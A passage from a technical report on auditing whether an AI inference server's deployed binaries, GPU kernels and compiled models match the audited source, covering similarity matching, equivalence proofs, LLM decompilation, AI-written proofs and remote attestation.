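The third column gives the false acceptance rate for one known kind of change, which is 3.6% for PatchAlign with decompiled code. React's results again show that finding the right code is not enough. When React used PatchAlign's search, it missed far fewer unpatched binaries but raised many more false alarms, so its accuracy hardly changed.

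All 14 errors in the last row occurred where PatchAlign gave no clear verdict. It found no relevant code in 20 binaries, which Wang and colleagues counted as patched, and returned "uncertain" for 8, which they counted as unpatched. Its verdicts on the other 468 were all correct. An auditor should therefore treat "not found" and "uncertain" as open questions, which in this test would have left 28 binaries for a person to examine.

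These tests need two versions of the source, and the auditor normally has only one. But the audited source will contain recent security fixes, and testing for them can reveal that the operator built the binary from an older version. The auditor can also write a second version, for example by removing a logging call, and test which version the binary contains. PatchAlign took about half an hour and 7 cents in language-model fees for each patch and binary, so 20 tests would take about ten hours and cost less than $2. The tests would not detect a change that nobody had thought to describe.

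### Suppliers who may be trying to deceive

The matching rates above come from programs that nobody had modified to mislead the tools. Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Fool Me If You Can* that changes that preserve a program's behaviour can lower the accuracy of learned similarity models. The published accuracy figures therefore apply to cases where the supplier is not trying to deceive.

BinPro's average error rate of 2.5% also does not measure the chance of missing a deliberate change, because a dishonest supplier chooses where to put the change. With such a supplier, a similarity match still helps a reviewer find the source function to read beside the binary one, but it is not a good reason to skip the reading. An exact comparison with a reference build is much safer because it reveals any change to the instructions or constants, however small.

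### Wording the finding

If an auditor writes that a binary "matches" its source, readers will probably assume that the two behave identically. "Verification was inconclusive" has the opposite fault if the auditor has accounted for most of the code. The wording should follow from the kind of evidence:

| Result | Supported wording | Wording to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| The overall similarity score is 81% | The binary probably comes from this program | The auditor verified 81% of the binary |
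| The tool ranked one source function first | This is the likely source of the function | The function is unchanged |
| The comparison found no unexplained strings, constants or calls | The comparison found no additions of these kinds | The function contains no backdoor |
| A patch-presence test found a fix | The binary contains this fix | The binary is up to date |

The sample finding below is for a version of the example in which the auditor obtained a compiler close to the operator's. The figures are invented.

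> The auditor compared the library in Annex A, which also gives its SHA-256 hash, with a reference build of the source version listed there. Of the library's 20,000 functions, 16,200 have the same instructions, constants and call targets as the reference build. A similarity tool matched another 3,100 to the audited source. The auditor read the 240 of these that handle network traffic, files, logging, token sampling or model weights, and found them consistent with the source. The other 2,860 probably come from the audited source, but the comparison does not rule out small changes to them. The auditor read the remaining 700 functions and found 690 consistent with the source. Annex B lists the 10 that the auditor could not explain. Apart from these, the auditor found no sign of code from outside the audited source. This finding does not prove that the library behaves exactly as the source specifies.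 For the 2,860 unread functions, it depends on the operator not having tried to disguise a change. It applies only to the file in Annex A, and the auditor did not check whether the operator's servers run that file.

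## Proving that binary and source behave the same

The sample finding left 2,860 functions that probably came from the audited source but might contain small changes. A proof of semantic equivalence would remove that doubt for every function it covered, because it considers all allowed inputs, including any that would trigger a backdoor. It would also work against a dishonest supplier, since it doesn't depend on how ordinary the code looks. Researchers have produced such proofs for small programs, and AI is making them much easier to produce, but nobody appears to have published one for an inference server.

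### Why no tool can settle every case

Suppose a tool could correctly determine whether any two programs behave the same. For any program M, we can write a program P that runs M with its output hidden and then prints "done", and a program Q that loops forever and prints nothing. If M stops, P prints "done" and so differs from Q. If M never stops, P prints nothing and behaves the same as Q. The tool's answer would therefore reveal whether M stops.

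Alan Turing's 1936 proof implies that no procedure can determine for every pair of programs whether they behave the same. If one existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction, so the prediction would be wrong. Real computers have finite memory, so an exhaustive check is possible in principle, but even a function with two 32-bit inputs has 2^64 input combinations, about 18 billion billion.

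The theorem still allows a tool that is always correct when it gives an answer but sometimes gives none. Compiled code suits such a tool because the compiler produces it from the source through a series of small changes, and there is usually a fairly simple reason why the two agree. A supplier could make an altered function too complicated to analyse, but the tool would then give no answer and the function would stay on the auditor's list.

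### One function, compared for every input

This function is adapted from an example in the 2025 paper on VeriBin, a tool for comparing binaries:

```c
int data[1024];

int foo(int a, int b) {
    if (a >= 1024 || a < 0)
        return -1;
    data[a] = bar(b);
    return 0;
}
```

The array has positions 0 to 1023, and the function rejects any other position, a, by testing whether a is less than 0 or greater than 1023. An optimising compiler will often merge these two tests into one. The binary can treat the 32 bits of a as an unsigned number, u. Any negative a gives a u greater than 1023, so the binary only has to test whether u is greater than 1023.

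Symbolic execution runs both versions with the symbols a and b instead of numbers. At each branch, it follows both directions and records the condition for taking each one.

| Path | Condition in the source | Condition in the binary | Effects in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | a ≥ 1024 or a < 0 | u > 1023 | Return −1 |
| Accept | 0 ≤ a ≤ 1023 | u ≤ 1023 | Call bar(b), store the result in data[a], return 0 |

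The effects agree, so the tool only has to show that the conditions agree. If a is zero or more, u equals a, and both versions reject anything above 1023. If a is negative, u equals a + 2^32, which is at least 2^31, so the binary rejects it, as the source does. The tool can check this automatically with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. The solver searches for a value that one version accepts and the other rejects, and establishes that there is none. The two versions are therefore equivalent for all 2^64 inputs, provided that the two copies of bar are also equivalent.

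Suppose the operator built the binary from an older version of the source without the test for negative numbers. The solver would find a counterexample such as a = −1, for which the source returns an error but the binary writes to memory just before the array. A failed comparison can give the auditor an input to test.

Loops need another technique, because a loop that can run any number of times has no finite list of paths. The tool instead looks for a relation between the two versions that holds on every pass, and finding the right one is often the hard part. For example, if a loop adds up an array of four-byte numbers, the source might track its position with an index i and the binary with an address p. The relation might then be that p equals the array's start plus 4i and that the two running totals are equal. The tool proves that the relation holds before the first pass, and that if it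 holds before a pass, it still holds afterwards.

### Comparing two binaries with VeriBin

*VERIBIN*, by Wu, Wu and colleagues, uses symbolic execution to check whether a security patch preserves a program's normal behaviour. The tool needs the original and patched binaries and the addresses of the changed functions, but no source code. It pairs the paths that the same valid inputs follow in the two versions. For each pair, it checks that both paths return the same value, write the same data to memory outside the function, and call the same functions with the same arguments.

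VeriBin's evaluation covered 86 pairs of binaries, from 5 kilobytes to 120 megabytes. It classified 80 of the pairs (93.0%) correctly and took about 22 minutes on average. It never approved an unsafe patch, so the six errors were safe patches that it failed to approve. An auditor would much prefer rejecting a safe patch to approving an unsafe one.

VeriBin sometimes needs a person's help. One patch replaced a function that writes out HTML with a more general one for XML. The two do the same job in that program, but VeriBin can't establish this, so it shows an analyst the difference and continues with the analyst's answer. That answer becomes an assumption of the proof. An auditor who used VeriBin should list every such answer in the finding, because one careless answer could lead VeriBin to accept a malicious call.

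VeriBin also approves patches that make a function reject more inputs, because many security fixes do that. A model server altered to refuse certain requests might therefore pass. An auditor needs the stricter test from the worked example, which requires both versions to accept exactly the same inputs. VeriBin doesn't handle patches that add or remove whole functions, so the auditor still has to match functions first.

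### Checking one compilation: the seL4 kernel

In translation validation, a separate tool runs after each compilation and tries to prove that the resulting binary preserves the behavior of its source. The compiler itself doesn't have to be proven correct, because a compilation mistake would make the check fail.

The main example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose developers had already proved that its C code met a detailed specification. That proof covered the binary only if GCC had compiled the code correctly. Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013), in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, closed the gap in three steps:

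1. They translated each C function into a graph of simple operations, following a formal definition of C.
2. They translated the machine code into the same kind of graph, using a formal model of what each ARM instruction does.
3. They used SMT solvers to prove, function by function, that the binary did only what the source allowed.

The result extended the earlier proof from 9,500 lines of C to the binary. It covered every function in the earlier proof when an unmodified GCC 4.5.1 compiled the kernel at -O1, and most of the kernel at -O2. Like the earlier proof, it omitted the assembly routines and the memory accesses that control hardware.

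The earlier proof also made this one easier by showing that the kernel never does anything that C leaves undefined, such as reading outside an array. An inference server has no such guarantee, and without it two builds can behave differently even when both are faithful to the source. For example, C does not define what happens when adding 1 to the largest possible int, so an optimising compiler may replace the test "x + 1 > x" with "true". At -O0, the same test usually gives "false" for the largest int, so a comparison of the two binaries would fail.

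### Proving the compiler correct: CompCert

Translation validation has to be repeated for every build. The developers of a verified compiler instead prove once that it correctly translates every program it accepts. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes CompCert, a verified compiler, as one of the first major successes of large-scale formal verification. CompCert's central theorem is that if the source has no undefined behaviour, the compiled program does only what the source allows. Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the theorem's proof.

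CompCert's correctness proof has held up well in practice. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested several compilers with random C programs. Every compiler produced wrong output for some programs, but CompCert's errors were only in parts that its proof did not cover.

CompCert's main limitation for an inference server is that it doesn't compile C++ or CUDA. It also doesn't generate the vector instructions that make inference fast on ordinary processors. Its proof ends at assembly code, so the assembler and linker need separate checks. The auditor must also show that the deployed binary came from CompCert, either by rebuilding it or with a proof of origin such as zero-knowledge compilation.

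*DeCompCert* (Priya, Shivakumar and colleagues, November 2026) reconstructs C, in nine stages, from assembly code that CompCert generated for 64-bit ARM processors. At several stages, unverified search programs propose what the code might have looked like before CompCert transformed it, and a validator that has been proved correct accepts or rejects each proposal. The first validator runs the corresponding stage of CompCert on the proposal and accepts it only if the result is exactly the original assembly. If all nine stages succeed, a theorem guarantees that the assembly matches every well-defined behaviour of the reconstructed C.

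In tests on assembly from about 2.16 million lines of C, DeCompCert succeeded in all 3,173 cases when it had the exact types of every function's arguments and results. Without those types, it succeeded in 59.2% of 3,164 cases on its own, and in 82.4% with suggestions from other tools, improved reconstruction and longer searches. When it fails, it returns no C code.

DeCompCert won't help many auditors directly, because it takes CompCert's assembly text as input rather than a finished binary, and anyone who has the source can recompile it. But its design, in which a reliable program checks whatever an unreliable one produces, could be useful elsewhere, especially when the unreliable program is a language model.

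### Decompiling with a language model

Language models can turn assembly, or a decompiler's rough output, into readable C. An auditor could try to recover a deployed binary's source this way and compare it with the audited source, but the recovered code can look right, compile and pass tests, yet still behave differently from the binary.

In *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026) examined 12,133 recovered functions that had passed all the tests supplied with existing benchmarks. They automatically generated new inputs for each original function, ran the original and recovered versions on them, and compared the return values and the data written to memory. The recovered version behaved differently for 4.9% of the functions, and in 77% of these cases the output changed without a crash.

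One function, decode6, finds a position in a grid whose columns are six units wide, except for a narrower last one. When a model called SK2Decompile recovered the function's code, it used one variable for both widths. The recovered code passed all ten supplied tests because none reached the last column, but failed 30 of the 100 generated ones. In one of the failed tests, it returned (8, −2), where the original returned (12, 6).

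The researchers also tested 291 functions from real libraries on GitHub.

| Method | Compiled | Matched the original on every input |
|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | 75% | 74% |
| LLM4Decompile, rewriting Ghidra's output | 90% | 62% |
| Hex-Rays | 81% | 78% |
| GLM-5.2, rewriting Hex-Rays's output | 80% | 71% |
| GLM-5.2, working from assembly | 41% | 28% |

Ghidra and Hex-Rays are traditional decompilers. LLM4Decompile made more of Ghidra's output compile, but fewer functions behaved correctly. Even the figures in the last column are upper limits, because a function that matched on every generated input might differ on others.

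In another test, LLM4Decompile's output lost a crash present in the original for 25 of 287 functions with known vulnerabilities. An auditor reading such output could conclude that a vulnerable binary was safe. Liu and colleagues traced many of the errors to invented details. When a traditional decompiler can't determine a type or name, it prints an obvious placeholder, whereas a language model tends to supply a plausible type or name. Among the recovered GitHub functions that compiled, 53% of those containing an invented field, type or function call behaved differently from the original, compared with 20% of the rest.

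Inference software would probably be harder than these C functions. An October 2026 survey by Kohli and colleagues, also titled *SoK*, tested recovery methods on 45,000 samples and found that they did worse on heavily optimised code and much worse on languages other than C. Another risk with public projects such as llama.cpp is that a model trained on the source could reproduce it from memory, even where somebody had altered the binary.

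Better models will make fewer of these mistakes, but a low error rate doesn't prove that any particular function was recovered correctly. An auditor can use recovered code to work out what a function is probably for and to decide where to look first. To use it as evidence, the auditor would have to compile it and prove the result equivalent to the function in the deployed binary.

### Proofs written by AI

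Language models can also write the proofs, and their mistakes matter much less here. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, so the model has to try again. The checker is small enough for people to verify carefully.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a formal verification company. The proofs concern compiled machine code, not source, so they do not depend on the compiler being correct.

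EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes how the project worked. The libraries already had fuzz tests, programs that feed them large numbers of generated inputs to try to make them crash. The team turned each of 239 tests into a mathematical statement that the compiled program will exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, for any input under 64 megabytes. Claude wrote the proofs in a few weeks, and Rocq checked them.

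These are strong results, but they don't establish equivalence with the source. A function that secretly raised the score of one token would satisfy the same statement, provided it never crashed. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make the general point that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. Claude also fixed bugs in some of the libraries first, so those proofs apply to the repaired versions, which an operator may not have installed.

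The model of the computer is another limit. The programs were single-threaded, included all their libraries in one file, and ran on RISC-V, a fairly simple type of processor. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a first step towards ordinary PCs, a proof about a complete run of a small x86 program on Linux. The proof assumes one specific processor, and the program is again single-threaded and includes its libraries. It uses glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, whose code is complicated even for simple tasks. The glibc string comparison for that processor has 316 instructions with 45 jumps, while the RISC-V version in a simpler library has 14 instructions with 4 jumps.

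Other projects have proved more than the absence of crashes. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the encryption library in the messaging app Signal, working from its unmodified 64-bit ARM machine code. One property is that stealing today's keys does not reveal earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions that people have to trust. An auditor could similarly have agents prove that a server's compiled sampling code meets a written specification, without comparing it with the source.

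### What remains out of reach for an inference server

Size is becoming less of an obstacle. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof, including roughly 600,000 for a binary with 18,000 instructions. That is about 33 lines per instruction. A library with 100 megabytes of machine code contains perhaps 25 million instructions, so at the same rate it would need over 800 million lines, between four and five times the project's total. This estimate is rough at best, because equivalence is a different property from what the project proved and proofs may grow faster than the code.

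An auditor with a good reference build needs proofs only for the functions that differ from it. If VeriBin took as long on each of the 2,860 unread functions as it does on an average patch, one machine would finish in about six weeks and 50 machines in less than a day. The tool would certainly fail on some functions, especially if a different compiler had rearranged them, but each successful proof would leave one fewer function to read.

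Concurrency is a more serious problem. A model server runs many threads at once, and even two threads with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. Changes that are harmless in a single thread can also matter when there are several. If a compiler swaps two writes to memory, the function's final result may be the same, but another thread could read the memory between the two writes. The seL4 binary proof and the Anthropic and Zellic proofs avoid this problem by covering code that runs one step at a time.

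Floating-point arithmetic complicates the proof because rounding can make the result depend on the order of operations. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. If both versions perform the same operations in the same order, a solver can treat each operation as an unknown function and ignore rounding. If a compiler setting allowed reordering, as it may on GPUs too, the versions are not strictly equivalent. The auditor would then have to prove that the difference stays below a limit small enough that it could not change which token the server selects.

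Closed libraries such as cuBLAS have no public source, so their binaries can't be proved equivalent to it. A proof can still cover the code around them. If both versions call the same library with the same inputs in the same order, the solver can assume both get the same results, whatever the library does. The library still needs a hash check against the vendor's release.

The best place to start is probably the sequential code that processes requests and loads weight files, because it uses mostly integers and its functions are fairly small.

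## GPU kernels, code compiled at run time and compiled models

Most of a language model's arithmetic runs on GPUs, whose machine code differs from that of ordinary processors. NVIDIA documents this code only briefly, and the server may generate some of it after the audit. An ordinary GPU kernel can't open a file or a network connection, so in that respect it is less worrying than other code. But it can change the numbers that determine which token the server selects, so an auditor must check kernels too.

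### From CUDA source to machine code

According to NVIDIA's guide, nvcc sends the kernels in a CUDA source file through NVIDIA's proprietary compilers. These first produce PTX, a readable assembly language for a virtual GPU, then translate it into SASS, the machine code of one real type of GPU. A file of SASS is called a cubin.

This kernel adds two arrays:

```c
__global__ void add(float *a, float *b, float *c) {
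    int i = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;
    c[i] = a[i] + b[i];
}
```

The GPU runs it in many threads at once, organised in blocks. Each thread works out its own position, i, and adds one pair of numbers. NVIDIA's *CUDA Binary Utilities* (2026) prints the PTX and SASS of a kernel like this one, and the main steps correspond closely:

| Step | PTX | SASS |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate i | `mad.lo.s32 %r4, %r2, %r3, %r1` | `IMAD R9, R0, UR6, R9` |
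| Load a[i] | `ld.global.f32 %f1, [%rd8]` | `LDG.E R2, desc[UR4][R2.64]` |
| Add | `add.f32 %f3, %f1, %f2` | `FADD R9, R2, R5` |
| Store c[i] | `st.global.f32 [%rd10], %f3` | `STG.E desc[UR4][R6.64], R9` |

PTX keeps integers and floating-point numbers in separate registers, such as %r4 and %f3. SASS puts both in the same registers, so R9 holds the position at first and the sum later. After the kernel's exit, the SASS listing also has a jump to itself and 14 instructions that do nothing, which is normal. *CuLifter* (Zhao, Pu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the compiler adds the endless loop in case a thread runs past the end of the kernel.

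SASS for one major generation of GPU will not run on another. nvcc can therefore pack several translations of a kernel into a "fat binary" inside the server's library. For example, the setting `--gpu-code=compute_80,sm_86,sm_89` includes SASS for two types of GPU and PTX for newer ones. When the program launches a kernel, NVIDIA's driver selects the most suitable version. If only the PTX is suitable, the driver compiles it at that point with its built-in compiler.

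The file in NVIDIA's example contains SASS and PTX for compute capability 10.0. Compute capability is NVIDIA's number for a GPU's generation and version. A 10.0 GPU would run the SASS, a 12.0 GPU would need the driver to compile the PTX, and a 9.0 GPU could not run the kernel. Two servers with identical files can therefore run different machine code. A driver update can also change the machine code without changing any of the server's own files, so the build record should include the driver version.

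The record should also cover two ways of changing nvcc's behaviour that an auditor won't find in the build scripts. The environment variables NVCC_PREPEND_FLAGS and NVCC_APPEND_FLAGS add options to every nvcc command, including macro definitions that can change which code gets compiled. nvcc lists the added options in its verbose log, which the auditor should ask for. For recent GPUs, nvcc also accepts an "Advanced Controls File" that overrides its normal compilation for a particular workload. The option `--objdir-as-tempdir` helps with byte comparison by keeping the name of a temporary file embedded in the output the same from one build to the next.

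### Looking inside the file

NVIDIA supplies two tools for examining GPU code. cuobjdump accepts a complete program or library, lists the cubins inside it, and extracts their SASS and any PTX. nvdisasm accepts only a cubin, but can also draw its control-flow graph and show which registers are in use at each instruction. If a file contains both finished GPU code and code intended for further linking, cuobjdump leaves out the code intended for linking unless it is run with `-all`.

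cuobjdump also prints the names of kernels where the file still has them. The name in NVIDIA's example is _Z3addPfS_S_, which encodes the function name "add" and three arguments that point to floating-point numbers. The names of C++ template functions encode their types in a similar way, so an auditor with a reference build can often tell the 16-bit version of a kernel from the 32-bit one by name alone. This avoids much of the difficulty that templates cause in stripped CPU code.

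The PTX and SASS in a fat binary should be translations of the same source, but the file format doesn't guarantee it. Somebody could alter the SASS of the add kernel and leave clean PTX for an auditor to read. To detect this, the auditor can compile the extracted PTX with ptxas, NVIDIA's offline PTX compiler, using the same ptxas version and options as the operator, and compare the result with the deployed SASS. This check is impossible if the file has no PTX. *NVLift* (Wan, Tan and Tian, 2026) notes that developers sometimes leave it out to save space or protect their intellectual property.

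Altered PTX beside clean SASS is just as dangerous, because a setting can make the driver use the PTX. NVIDIA's *CUDA Environment Variables* describes CUDA_FORCE_PTX_JIT, which makes the driver ignore a program's SASS and compile its PTX instead. NVIDIA also documents a variable that turns off compilation of embedded PTX. An auditor needs to know how the operator has set both variables.

### Comparing GPU code without identical bytes

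If the auditor has the same version of nvcc, comparing SASS is fairly simple. The auditor extracts the cubins from both builds, pairs the kernels by name and compares their instructions. This works even when internal names change between builds, which can make whole-file hashes differ.

The comparison should include the scheduling data stored with each instruction. According to Wan and colleagues, an instruction on the Turing generation takes up 128 bits, 24 of which specify scheduling details such as how long the processor must wait and which earlier operations must finish first. Removing a wait could make the add kernel use a[i] before it has arrived from memory.

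Matching is much harder without the operator's compiler. No published study appears to measure how well any method recognises similar functions in SASS or matches SASS directly to CUDA source. BinPro, BinDiff, HermesSim and the other tools discussed so far have no reported results on SASS, and some of the features they rely on behave differently in GPU code.

Constants can look different in the SASS than in the source. Zhao and colleagues show a kernel that has to multiply a position by 4, the size of a floating-point number in bytes. The SASS loads the 4 with a floating-point instruction whose constant appears as 2.384185791015625e-07, because that number in 16-bit floating-point format has the same bits as the integer 4. A tool that searches for the source's constants would miss the 4, and a person could easily mistake the unfamiliar number for tampering.

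Function boundaries and data flow are also harder to recover. The compiler can place a helper function inside the kernel's block of code without a separate name, so a matcher may count one function where the source has two. Some instructions use far more registers than they list. One matrix instruction on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs lists four operands but uses 164 registers, so a tool that tracked only those four operands would miss most of the calculation.

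One way forward is lifting, which translates machine code into LLVM's intermediate language so that existing analysis tools can work on it. Wan and colleagues' tool, NVLift, handles 47 types of instruction, which make up 88.39% of the instructions in 18 NVIDIA libraries. Of the 11 kernels the researchers lifted, five gave correct results and six made invalid memory accesses.

CuLifter, published two months later, got much further, lifting all 11,977 kernels in the test, including kernels from NVIDIA's closed libraries. It infers the type of each value from the instructions that use it. FADD, for example, adds floating-point numbers, so its inputs and output must be floating-point. CuLifter carries the type through instructions that copy or move the value. Where an integer instruction uses the same value, CuLifter inserts an explicit type conversion that leaves the bits unchanged.

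Zhao and colleagues could check only 3,584 of those kernels by running them, and 3,452 (96.3%) gave the right output. Outside the closed libraries, 16-bit results could differ by 1% and still count as right. That tolerance is reasonable for testing a lifter but too loose for an auditor looking for a small change to the logits. The 8,393 kernels they could not check this way are valid code but may not behave like the originals.

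An auditor could lift both the deployed kernel and the reference kernel, then compare them with similarity tools or a solver. This looks like the most promising approach when the compilers differ, but nobody seems to have tested it. PNF Software's *Reversing Nvidia GPU's SASS code* describes a disassembler and an experimental decompiler that an auditor could use to read single kernels by hand. Both support NVIDIA GPUs from Volta to Blackwell.

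### Recovering CUDA from PTX

Language models have had some success decompiling PTX, which is easier to read than SASS. Kohli and colleagues' survey, *SoK*, lists 18 methods of recovering source code with language models, of which only PtxDec handles GPU code. Sun, Tang and colleagues presented PtxDec in 2025 in *Enhancing LLM to Decompile Optimized PTX to Readable CUDA for Tensor Programs*.

To train PtxDec, the researchers had two compilers generate different versions of each part of published neural networks, which gave them 400,000 pairs of CUDA and PTX kernels. PtxDec also shortens the PTX by 41% on average before passing it to the model, by folding unrolled loops back into ordinary ones. Without this step, the smaller of its two models correctly recovered only 52.57% of kernels, down from 90.89%.

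The researchers ran each recovered kernel and its original on the same inputs and compared the outputs.

| Model | Correct on compiler-generated kernels | Correct on hand-optimised kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B without the special training | 24.44% | 15.67% |
| PtxDec, 7 billion parameters | 90.89% | 29.10% |
| PtxDec, 32 billion parameters | 91.45% | 60.31% |

The test kernels in the middle column came from the same collection as the training data, so the last column is a better guide to performance on unfamiliar code. Inference servers contain both kinds. Newer models would probably do better. As with decompiled C, though, a kernel that passes the tests is not necessarily correct. In one case PtxDec used the same position for arrays of different shapes, although the original code calculated them separately. An auditor can use PtxDec to find out roughly what a kernel does, then check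 the details in the PTX.

### Kernels that do not exist yet

All of this assumes that the auditor has a kernel to examine, but vLLM generates some kernels only at startup, using torch.compile and Triton. NVIDIA's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* notes that Triton can produce PTX, so these kernels go through the same final translation as CUDA code. Their code depends on the model, the GPU, the library versions and the server's settings.

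The machine code may also depend on chance. With automatic tuning, the compiler builds several versions of a kernel, times each one on the GPU and keeps the fastest. If two versions are almost equally fast, small variations in timing can decide which is kept, so two identical servers may end up with different machine code. A kernel can have a very large number of possible versions. Sun and colleagues report that the compiler TVM divided the image-recognition model ResNet50 into 39 parts, and that they could generate thousands of programs for each part, all meant to do that part's calculation.

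Suppose the operator rewrites the add kernel in Triton, and the server tries versions that process 256, 512 or 1,024 numbers per block. The auditor can deal with these versions in four ways.

The operator can compile the kernel ahead of time. It runs the tuning once, finds that a block size of 512 is fastest and ships that cubin with the release. The auditor compiles the Triton source with the same tools and block size and compares the bytes. The server must not be able to compile a replacement, so the operator should make the cache read-only and remove the compilers from the machine. It should also turn off PTX compilation in the driver, although this alone would not stop Triton, which can run ptxas itself. A missing kernel then causes an error, which is much easier to notice than an unexpected kernel. The operator has to prepare a set of kernels for every type of GPU it uses, and may have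 to prepare more whenever the model changes.

If the operator wants to keep tuning at startup, the auditor can compile all three versions of the add kernel beforehand and list their hashes. Once a server has finished starting up, the hash of its cached kernel should match one of them, and any kernel without a match needs an explanation. The auditor should hash each kernel separately, because 100 kernels with three versions each require 300 reference hashes, whereas a single hash of the whole cache could have 3^100 legitimate values.

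The driver keeps its own cache of the code it compiles from PTX, normally in ~/.nv/ComputeCache on Linux. On a server, the cache holds up to 1 GiB by default, and the driver deletes older entries when it needs room. An operator can also turn the cache off. According to NVIDIA, the driver then compiles the PTX again each time the program runs. The auditor would then have no file to hash, so it is better to avoid driver compilation by including SASS for every GPU in use.

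Some servers generate too many kernels to list. The auditor can instead audit the generator by checking that the server's copies of PyTorch, Triton and ptxas are the expected ones and accepting whatever they produce. For the add kernel, this would cover an unanticipated block size, such as 2,048. This approach requires more trust because Triton's compiler is a large C++ program that needs its own comparison with source, and ptxas and the driver are closed source. The auditor also has to check the generator's inputs, because a setting that adds a custom transformation could change the add kernel even when every tool is the expected copy.

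The last option is for the auditor to rebuild the kernels by starting the audited server on a machine with the same GPU, driver and libraries as the operator's, and then compare them with the operator's kernels. This is useful when the operator has kept no record of the tuning. Tuning may still choose different settings on the two machines, for example a block size of 1,024 on the auditor's and 512 on the operator's, so the auditor should match the operator's block size before treating a difference as suspicious. If the operator did record its choices, the auditor may not need the GPU at all, since the compiler usually needs it only to time the candidate settings.

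Freezing works best for a server that changes slowly, because the auditor can finish the work before release. For a server that changes often, checking each kernel's hash against a list and auditing the generator to cover kernels that are not on the list is a reasonable compromise.

### Closed libraries

An auditor cannot match cuBLAS to source code because it is closed, and the same is true of cuDNN and TensorRT, NVIDIA's libraries for neural networks. The auditor can show only that the file on the server is the one in NVIDIA's signed release. To do this, the auditor gets the release directly from NVIDIA, checks the signature on the package, and compares the hash of each library with that of the operator's copy. A match rules out only tampering by the operator after NVIDIA signed the release.

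The comparison takes more work if the operator has linked the library into a larger program, because there is no separate file to hash. The auditor can extract the cubins from the program and look for them in NVIDIA's static version of the library. NVIDIA says its GPU linker ignores objects that contain no relocatable GPU code, so the cubins in those objects should be the same in both files. Relocatable code may change during linking, so the auditor would have to repeat the linking with the same linker.

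An auditor who isn't satisfied with a vendor's signature can test the library's behaviour, for example by comparing its matrix products with those of an open library such as CUTLASS. The results may differ slightly because of rounding, and no number of tests will rule out the possibility that the library behaves differently on one particular input. Lifting could eventually allow closer inspection. For now, an audit report should list every closed library by version and hash, and state that nobody compared it with its source code.

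### Models compiled into programs

TVM and similar compilers can turn a whole model into an executable or library. The layers become machine code, and the file may contain the weights too. An auditor then has no Python description of the model to read and perhaps no separate weight file to hash. The best check is again to rebuild the file from the original model, using the same compiler version and the operator's tuning records.

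Even a matching rebuild does not show that the compiled model behaves like the original. Studies have found that deep-learning compilers can change a model's answers to some inputs. Anyone relying on a safety evaluation should therefore check that the evaluators tested the compiled version, or at least repeat a good part of the evaluation on it.

If a rebuild is impossible, the auditor can try to recover the model from the file. Two research tools, DnD and BTD, analyse the machine code to work out which mathematical operation each part performs, how the parts connect, and where the weights are. DnD identifies operations from the structure of their loops, while BTD also uses machine learning. The auditor could compare the recovered weights with those of the evaluated model, but probably not by hash, because compilers often rearrange or combine weights.

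*Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, presented in February 2026) points out that methods of this kind recover a model's mathematics but ignore the code that implements it, so an investigator can't run a recovered model that has customised layers. The paper's tool, ZEN, recovers both the mathematics and the code from a copy of a running machine's memory. It finds the weights and layers with existing methods, then collects the compiled Python functions that implement those layers. It compares the result with a library of known base models, picks the closest one, and lists the functions that are new or changed.

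In one test, ZEN narrowed the 59,054 functions in the memory of a drone's object-recognition system down to the 342 that belonged to the model. It correctly identified the base model as YoloV5, a public image-recognition model, and found nine added classes, eight added functions and three changed functions. ZEN identified the right base model for all 21 systems tested, seven of which were unmodified base models. It also rebuilt working copies that matched the originals' performance or came very close.

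The list of changes is the most useful part for an auditor. If ZEN used the audited server's Python code as its base, a faithful server should produce an empty list. Hashing the Python files on disk can't replace this check, because a program can load or replace functions after it starts.

Identifying the base model is less helpful, since ZEN's comparison ignores the values of the weights. Llama 3, for example, scored 0.99 out of 1 for mathematical similarity to Llama 2, although Meta trained it separately. An operator who secretly retrained a model would get the same result as one who had not. To detect this, the auditor would have to compare the weights that ZEN recovers with those of the evaluated model. The tests also included only models whose base was already in the library, so they don't show how ZEN would handle an unfamiliar base.

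ZEN's developers tested it only on Python systems. They think the approach could extend to C and C++, but it does not yet cover servers like llama.cpp. ZEN also needs an intact copy of the machine's memory, and hardware encryption can prevent the auditor from getting one. A copy from a busy inference server would probably contain users' prompts, so the operator would have good reason to refuse unless the auditor could use a test machine instead.

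## Confirming that the checked software is what the server runs

Every check so far has examined a file or a copy of a machine's memory, and these checks don't by themselves show what the live server is running. Remote attestation can link the checked software to the server. The auditor can also recompute some of the server's answers and see whether they match bit for bit.

### Remote attestation, step by step

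Remote attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a machine whose memory the processor encrypts so that even the operator's administrators cannot read or change it. On recent server processors, this environment can hold a whole virtual machine with its own operating system. For a model server, attestation goes like this:

1. The auditor works out the hash that the audited build should produce, called the reference value.
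2. When the operator starts the virtual machine, the processor hashes the contents of its initial memory. This hash is the measurement.
3. The auditor sends the machine a random number, so that the operator can't reply with an old report.
4. The processor puts the measurement and the random number in a report and signs it with a key that never leaves the hardware.
5. The auditor checks the signature against certificates from the processor's manufacturer, then compares the measurement with the reference value.

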